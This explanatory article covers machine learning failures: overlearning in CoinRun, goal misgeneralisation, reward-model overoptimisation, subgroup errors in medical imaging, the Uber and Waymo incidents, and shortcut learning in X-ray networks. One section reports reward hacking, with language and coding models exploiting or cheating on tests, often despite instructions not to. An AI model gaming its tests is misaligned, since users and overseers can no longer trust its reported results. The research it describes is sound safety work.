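They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows the share of levels that two types of network solved.

| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, new | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
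| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

The simple network overlearned substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and slightly even with 16,000. A maze game was even harder. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed completely only with 128,000 training mazes.

Weight penalties helped, but making the game or the agent's choices more random helped more. One version replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones, which probably works because a memorised sequence of moves is no use once a random move interrupts it.

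### When the coin moves

In all of Cobbe and colleagues' levels, including the new ones, the coin was at the right-hand end. Their test could therefore show that an agent had learned to finish unfamiliar levels, but not whether it was going for the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) put the coin in random places in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

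Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Under new conditions, an agent still acts capably but gets little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. It is the counterpart of a shortcut in a classifier. They argue that it may be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent can do more damage in pursuit of the wrong goal.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, shows that a success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident. An agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

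More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variety. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept heading there even after training with the cheese in a moderately larger area around that corner. There doesn't seem to be a general rule for how much variety is enough.

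It was also hard to tell what the CoinRun agent had learned instead. The agent had two parts, one that chose moves and one that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there, although its reward estimates were higher for staying beside the wall. So the first part had learned something like "move right" and the second something like "be at the wall". Neither was the intended criterion, and no one could have told them apart using the ordinary levels.

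### Optimising a learned reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers often collect human judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. The reward model makes mistakes, so the chatbot can learn to produce answers that score highly even though people would not prefer them.

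Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this does. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored its outputs with the gold model. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

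They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model's weights change. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The gold score, relative to its starting value, follows

- d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
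- d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. Choosing the best of about 6 answers then improves the true score by 0.75, and choosing the best of about 150 improves it by 1, which is the peak. Choosing the best of 22,000 improves it by only 0.75 again. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

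Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If true quality and the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, true quality still rises by half a point on average for each extra point of predicted reward. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

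Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence, which developers often add to keep the language model close to its starting point, worked only like early stopping, ending the optimisation sooner without raising the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

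Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow only about as fast as log M, since optimising further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More comparisons help, but slowly. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Their experiments selected among existing answers instead of retraining the language model, and they used no human judges.

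The rise and fall isn't inevitable, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. Some problems also don't show up in an overall curve. In the robot experiments of *CriticHack* (2026), the success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common.

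### Measurements in recent language models

This still happens in recent language models, sometimes much faster than in the 2022 curves. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, its reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the finished model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Although less accurate, its answers looked more like a lawyer's work because they were longer and had more citations and legal jargon.

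In a milder case that reached the public, several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, explains that a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. OpenAI then used some of the model's own outputs as training data, which spread the habit to other personalities. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality accounted for 66.7% of them but only 2.5% of responses. The habit was harmless, and easy to notice because the word was so odd, but a reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice would be much harder to spot.

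Programming models often exploit the tests that check their work, as recent figures collected in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) show. The evaluation group METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit the tests in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks. The company Cursor had another model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a coding benchmark, and it judged that 63% of the successful solutions had been looked up. In METR's 2025 tests, the rate of cheating was 80% whether or not the models were asked not to cheat.

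These figures come from evaluations, so they don't by themselves show that training caused the behaviour. The best evidence for that in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares two related models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the test in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This comparison covers only one family of models on one benchmark, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling rates from different tests. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend by capability.

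### Telling the failures apart

A network can get an excellent training score by fitting chance patterns in the sample, learning the wrong goal or exploiting errors in the reward, and it takes different evidence to reveal each of these problems.

| Failure | Reward on new cases from the same source | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting accidents of the sample | lower than in training | a held-out test |
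| Learning the wrong goal | high | cases in which the learned goal and the intended one disagree |
| Exploiting errors in the reward | high | a separate measure of the intended result |

The lender's credit-limit network could fail in any of these ways. If it recognises individual borrowers and predicts their job losses, it will do worse on borrowers outside its training data, and training it on more histories will help.

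Suppose instead that reliable borrowers in the training data all paid by direct debit, and the network learned to raise the limit of anyone who does. Like the branch 7 rule, this rule will work on new borrowers until conditions change, for example if the bank makes direct debit compulsory.

Or the bank may have rewarded the network for interest charged instead of interest paid. The network can then score well by lending more to people who will never repay. Its reward will be high on every borrower, old or new, and further training will make it better at getting that reward. The bank will find the mistake only if it also counts the money borrowers pay back.

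Some failures are hard to classify. Rogero gives a pneumonia network that recognised which hospital a scan came from as an example of reward hacking, but by the table it had learned the wrong goal, since it performed worse at unfamiliar hospitals. A learned reward can also be wrong because the reward model overlearned the comparisons it was trained on. More comparisons then help, as Gao and colleagues found, even though the chatbot itself has not overlearned anything.

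## What does underlearning look like in a system in use?

Underlearning is easy to spot when a network does badly on everything, as the "always no" rule did in the loan example. A network in use has usually passed a test, so its underlearning tends to affect only some kinds of case, and its overall error rate may look fine. Underlearning can come from too little capacity, too little training, training data that leaves out some kinds of case, or inputs that lack the needed information.

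### Four causes

A network has too little capacity when no setting of its weights expresses the right rule. Suppose that borrowers are paid either monthly or yearly, and that they repay a loan if its repayments follow the same schedule as their pay and default if not. A single unit that adds up weighted inputs can get at most three of the four combinations of pay and repayment schedule right, however many loan files it trains on. A network with a hidden layer can get all four right.

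A network trained too little fails to fully learn a rule it could have learned. If training in the first section's example had stopped after one step, a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would still have refused the reliable borrower. Underlearning is most likely for rare kinds of cases, because few examples adjust the weights to fit them. Early stopping can make this worse, since a rare but real pattern is hard to tell from a clerical error until there are enough examples of it.

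The bank may also have no files from people with yearly pay. The held-out test then has none either, so both error rates stay low. The network will still give such an applicant a score, based on what it learned from everyone else.

Finally, the files may record how much people earn but not when they receive it. Two applicants with identical files can then have different outcomes, and no network can tell them apart. This difference counts as noise in the formula from the first section, but if the bank adds pay dates to the files, some of it becomes a pattern the network can learn.

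Developers can partly separate these causes by experiment, but only once someone has noticed which group is affected. If a larger network or longer training reduces the error on that group, capacity or training was the problem. If neither helps, they can collect more examples from that group. If identical files still have different outcomes, they should look for a missing input.

### How an average hides a group

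Suppose the bank tests its network on 1,000 applicants, and 5% of them have yearly pay.

| Applicants | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay | 950 | 925 | 97.4% |
| Yearly pay | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The network is 95% accurate overall, but for people with yearly pay it is no more accurate than a coin toss. Training does little to correct this because it reduces the average error, and one extra percentage point of accuracy on the large group lowers that average as much as 19 points on the small group.

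Measuring each group separately would expose the problem, but it takes a bigger test than most people expect. With 50 cases, the standard error on that 50% is about 7 points. A test of 200 applicants would include only about ten people with yearly pay, so a bad result could easily be luck. The bank would also have to think of checking pay frequency. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 possible groups, most of them too small to test.

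### Missed diagnoses

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of failure in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays and on a combination of collections, then counted how often the networks labeled sick patients "no finding". If a hospital used such a network to decide which scans to read first, those patients might wait longest.

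The networks missed disease more often in under-served groups. In data from a Boston hospital, these included women, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The networks missed disease even more often in people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. They also tended to flag healthy people as sick less often in the same groups, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the missed disease.

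That pattern could have another cause, though. If a group's scores are all somewhat lower, a single threshold produces more of one kind of mistake and fewer of the other, even when the network ranks patients within the group well. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, argued that such gaps could also come from different disease rates and from errors in the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The earlier study is therefore strong evidence that averages hid unequal error rates, but weaker evidence that underlearning caused them.

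Later work suggests the gaps are hard to close. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that corrections could close them on data like the training data, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models that learn from images together with text. Compared with radiologists, these models still underdiagnosed marginalised groups, and underdiagnosis rates were even higher for subgroups such as Black women.

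### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. A test car from Uber's self-driving unit was approaching at about 45 mph, with its automated system in control and an operator in the driver's seat. The car hit her at about 39 mph and killed her. This timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did.

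| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
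| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres even within the software's own braking limits. It didn't brake for her because the software kept predicting that she would stay out of its path.

The shifting labels are probably the learned part of this failure. The NTSB notes that such systems rely on machine learning, and developers usually train the component that classifies objects from examples. Most of what turned a wrong label into a crash was design:

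- Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road.
- It treated objects with the label "other" as stationary, and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane.
- It had no built-in expectation that a pedestrian away from a crossing might cross. It could predict this only from her measured speed, and only while it continuously labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

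The boundary between learned and designed failures isn't sharp. In one passage, the NTSB attributes even the failure to label her a pedestrian to the system's design, which made no provision for people outside crossings. But software that kept her earlier positions could have predicted her path without ever labeling her correctly.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to hold back braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the automated system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car's emergency braking avoided the collision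 in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

Uber must have known that pedestrians also cross roads away from crossings. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had met people crossing elsewhere, and the company trained operators to expect them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep its tracking history and allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, a later version identified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version differed in both classification and design, so the simulation can't show which improvement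 mattered more.

### Robotaxis and school buses

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In 2025, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began passing stopped buses. The official record doesn't establish that this was another recognition failure, although it looked like one.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened its first investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), in October 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car yielding to a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on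 while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

The prediction method may well have been a neural network, but Waymo described a designed priority that overrode the duty to stay put, and its fix changed that priority.

The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past.

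On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. It has not yet determined the causes. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

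One hint of underlearning comes from Waymo's statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo said it had worked with the school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions. Some patterns may have been missing from the training data, but the collection could also have been a precaution. In the same statement, Waymo claimed 12 times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. Even if that is true, it may reveal little about how the cars handle school buses, because these are a tiny share of what a robotaxi encounters.

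### Can a program predict underlearning?

Sehra, Flores and Montañez (2021) proved in *Undecidability of Underfitting in Learning Algorithms* that no program can always predict whether a method will underfit, that is, never learn what it needs to. Bashir and colleagues proved the same for overfitting.

Their definition compares two amounts of information. The information that a learning algorithm transfers from a dataset d to a model g is

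log₂(p(g | d) / p(g))

where p(g) is the probability that training produces g when the data could be anything, and p(g | d) is the probability given this particular dataset. The information in the dataset is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the right labels from the inputs, or of the uncompressed data if that is shorter. The model underfits if the first amount is smaller than the second. An algorithm that outputs "always no" whatever the data are transfers nothing, since both probabilities are 1.

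Sehra and colleagues prove that no program, even with unlimited time, can correctly determine for every learning algorithm and dataset whether the algorithm will underfit at every stage of training. They adapt the halting-problem argument about overfitting. Their algorithm starts with a model that answers "no" to every input and keeps it unless some other program eventually stops. If that program stops, the algorithm memorises its single training example, which is enough to end the underfitting.

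As with overfitting, a bank or hospital can still measure the errors of the network it has trained. Sehra and colleagues point out that exact predictions are also still possible for some classes of algorithm, such as those with a fixed capacity, and that it may be possible to bound the probability of underfitting.

The definition also doesn't cover every failure that matters in practice. In the proof, the model that no longer underfits gives the opposite label to every input except the one it memorised, so it could be useless on new cases. A network could also extract all the information in the bank's files and still fail people with yearly pay if the files include no such people.

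### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

A network often gives confident scores to cases it has learned nothing about. The single unit from the first section, with weights 2 and −1 and constant −0.3, gave an ordinary applicant a score of 0.69. Another applicant might have a debt figure of 8 and a job-stability figure of 5, both ten times the ordinary applicant's and far outside the training data. The sum is then 16 − 5 − 0.3 = 10.7, and the score is 0.99998. The unit doesn't store the range of its training data, so a more extreme input produces a more extreme score.

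A network is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 default. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that many modern networks were overconfident even on ordinary test cases. Dividing the sums that determine the final scores by a constant chosen on validation data corrected this surprisingly well. But it doesn't fix the strange applicant's score. If the constant is 2, that score stays above 0.99, while the familiar applicant's falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

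The usual remedy is abstention, in which the network passes some cases to a person instead of deciding them. The bank could send every applicant with a score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a loan officer. This catches borderline cases but misses unfamiliar ones with extreme scores, so the bank also needs to check the input, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest file in the training data.

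Whether abstaining helps also depends on what happens next. The Waymo car in Austin stopped and requested help, but a person gave it the wrong answer. At 45 mph there may be no time to request help, and the Uber software's one-second pause used up most of the time left to react.

### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, is a way of choosing when to abstain. It gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It works with any network, even an inaccurate one.

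Suppose the bank wants 90% coverage and has 99 calibration cases, meaning files with known outcomes that it did not use in training. For each, it calculates

score = 1 − the probability the network gave to the recorded outcome

A high score means the network was badly wrong. The bank sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.7. For a new applicant, the set then includes every outcome that the network gives a probability of at least 0.3. An applicant with a 10% probability of default gets the set "repay". An applicant with a 69% probability gets both "default" and "repay", so the bank sends that file to a loan officer.

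The guarantee holds because the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores (ignoring ties), if the new applicant comes from the same source as the calibration cases. The set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. The new score then ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100, which has a probability of 90%. Using the 89th score would give only 89%.

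This argument doesn't depend on why the network gave its scores, so it works without knowing the decision criterion. It requires new cases to resemble the old ones, so it fails under distribution shift. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 cases, a particular bank's coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

The decisions the network makes alone can be right less than 90% of the time, even when 90% of all its answers are right. Suppose 30 of every 100 applicants get both outcomes and the other 70 get one. An answer with both outcomes is always right, so only 60 of the 70 single answers, or about 86%, need to be right for the total to reach 90%.

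The guarantee also doesn't hold for each group separately. If coverage is 92% for people with monthly pay and 52% for the 5% with yearly pay, the average is still 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. The counting argument depends on the new applicant being a random draw from everyone. Once the bank knows that the applicant has yearly pay, the ranks are no longer equally likely, because the network tends to make larger errors for people with yearly pay, so their scores cluster near the top.

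The bank can restore the guarantee by calibrating each group separately, if it knows which groups matter and has enough cases from each. About five of the 99 calibration cases would be people with yearly pay. The chance that the next such person's score is no higher than the largest of those five is only 5 in 6, or 83%, and reaching 90% takes at least nine cases. Until the bank has nine, it can keep the guarantee for this group only by listing both outcomes for everyone in it, which means sending all of them to a loan officer.

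## How can a network pass its tests by using the wrong criterion?

Teachers of machine learning often tell a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network that could find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers trained one on photographs of woods with and without tanks. It also correctly classified the photographs they had kept back for testing, but it did no better than guessing on a fresh set. Someone eventually noticed that all the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

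The tank story probably never happened. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post, traces it to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend" and cited no source. Hubert Dreyfus told it again that year in a book, without the word "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a longer investigation, collects about twenty versions. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were and even whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather, and none can be traced to a report or a named researcher.

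The most likely origin of the story is a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks in photographs. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but apparently never claimed that anyone had confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. By Kanal's account, it went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their group's image processing removed overall brightness, so their system probably couldn't have made this mistake.

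*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that people should stop telling the story because it exaggerates a real problem. Developers now adjust images for brightness, alter them at random during training and usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. That makes a pure brightness detector unlikely. But the hospital networks described below also started from such a network and still learned to use cues unrelated to disease.

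### A marker that beats the real sign

Suppose a hospital trains a network on 1,000 chest scans, half of them from patients with a disease. Technicians sometimes place a small metal marker in the picture. Because of the hospital's routines, the marker appears on 450 of the 500 scans of sick patients and 50 of the 500 scans of healthy ones, so it agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of cases. The true sign of the disease, a faint shadow on the lung, agrees with the diagnosis in 85%. A network that uses only one cue will use the marker, because that gives fewer errors.

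| Test scans | Accuracy using the marker | Accuracy using the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scans from the same hospital | 90% | 85% |
| A hospital where the marker is unrelated to the disease | 50% | 85% |
| A hospital where healthy patients usually have the marker | 10% | 85% |

Using both cues is no more accurate than using the marker alone if their errors are independent. The marker multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a missing shadow divides them by 0.85/0.15 = 5.7, so a scan with the marker but no shadow has odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 61% probability of disease. The best rule that uses both cues therefore follows the marker whenever they disagree, which gives the same yes-or-no answers as the marker alone.

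The marker rule is 90% accurate on both training and held-out scans, so this isn't overlearning in the strict sense. The marker really is linked to the disease at this hospital, so more scans from there would only confirm the link, just as more files from the bank would have confirmed the branch 7 rule.

A network can have both problems at once. A large network could follow the marker and also memorise the 100 exceptions, which would give it 100% accuracy in training and about 90% on held-out scans. Early stopping would prevent the memorising but leave the marker rule in place.

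### Which hospital took the X-ray?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested for this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using data from one or two of these sources, then tested each network on held-out X-rays from the same source and on X-rays from elsewhere.

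The table gives the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training data | AUC, same source | AUC, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

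The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on the mixture, but only 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones alone. The two lower scores are about the same as those of the networks trained at a single hospital, so the extra data seems to have helped little. The network did better on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of NIH's did. Anyone who can tell the two hospitals apart can therefore rank most patients correctly. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital, which scored 0.861.

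A network trained to tell which hospital an X-ray came from was right about 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue. Cropping them out wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

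Zech and colleagues then tested whether pneumonia networks used this. They built training sets of the same size, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
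| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on new X-rays from the familiar hospitals and worse on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. The gains at the familiar hospitals are much more certain, and they are what a shortcut would produce.

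A network trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

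### COVID-19 networks

In 2020 several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this set-up by combining 408 images of COVID-19 patients, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with 112,120 older NIH images. They built a second dataset in which the positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain, expecting it to offer fewer shortcuts. Then they trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

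DeGrave and colleagues found AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out images from the training source and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the networks lost roughly half their advantage over guessing. Performance also dropped for networks trained on the Spanish data, for simpler networks, and when the positive test images were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

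The most direct evidence came from editing the images. In one test, the researchers moved the left–right marker from a COVID-19 patient's X-ray to the X-ray of someone without the disease. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had such an effect. The networks could probably also detect real signs of disease, but didn't depend on them.

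A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, so a difference in infection rates between men and women could raise the score in both. Zech and colleagues describe a more troubling possibility, that a network might learn to identify a collapsed lung by the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. The network could then pass tests at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who have no tube and most need a diagnosis.

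It is unclear how often such networks have affected patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the COVID-19 networks was probably "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* objects that if this kind of failure were common, people could list many systems in use that it had ruined. The X-ray studies show how easily research networks learn shortcuts, and that a good test score doesn't rule them out, but they don't answer that objection.

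More careful data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts and found that image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled. The same detectors found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals curated, though those could still contain other kinds.

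### Confident answers from meaningless fragments

A shortcut doesn't have to be a recognisable object, such as a marker. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), researchers at MIT looked for small sets of pixels that were enough on their own for a network to classify an image confidently. In outline, the method blanks out the pixels that matter least to the network's confidence and stops just before the confidence falls below a chosen level. If a cancer network remained confident when given only the pixels showing a ruler, its developers would know that something was wrong.

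The researchers found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs from the random-label experiment, stayed confident when 95% of an image was blanked out, even though people couldn't make sense of the remaining pixels. Averaging several networks and randomly hiding parts of the input during training partly reduced this overinterpretation.

These fragments often occur with the right answer throughout the dataset, so using them improves a network's score on the held-out test. But this result is weaker evidence than the marker swap, because it shows only that a fragment is enough for a confident answer. The network may still use other parts of the image when they are available.

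### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A network encodes a cue if someone can recover the cue from its internal activity. It relies on the cue if changing the cue changes its output. The two are easy to confuse, but a network can encode a cue without relying on it. For example, it could encode the metal marker perfectly in its middle layers but give it a weight of zero in the last layer. Moving the marker would then not change the diagnosis.

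Zech and colleagues' hospital detector showed only that the X-rays contained enough information to identify the hospital. The experiment with different pneumonia rates showed that pneumonia networks used this information. Other researchers have found that networks don't always use the information available to them. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), tests have shown that clinical networks often encode age or sex, but that this doesn't always lead to unfair predictions.

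In pathology, networks examine images of stained tissue. Laboratories use different stains and scanners, which affect the whole image. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite networks that appeared to detect cancer but had learned the staining patterns of particular laboratories, which happened to coincide with malignant samples.

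Many newer pathology systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a broad collection of images and then adapt to particular diagnoses. Such a model may well encode which laboratory prepared a slide. Whether the finished system relies on this information depends largely on the data used to adapt it. Using the stain to identify the laboratory reduces the training error if most of the malignant samples came from one laboratory, but does not help if the proportion of malignant samples was the same at every laboratory. A tester could check for this reliance by recolouring an image to match another laboratory's stain, without changing the tissue, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

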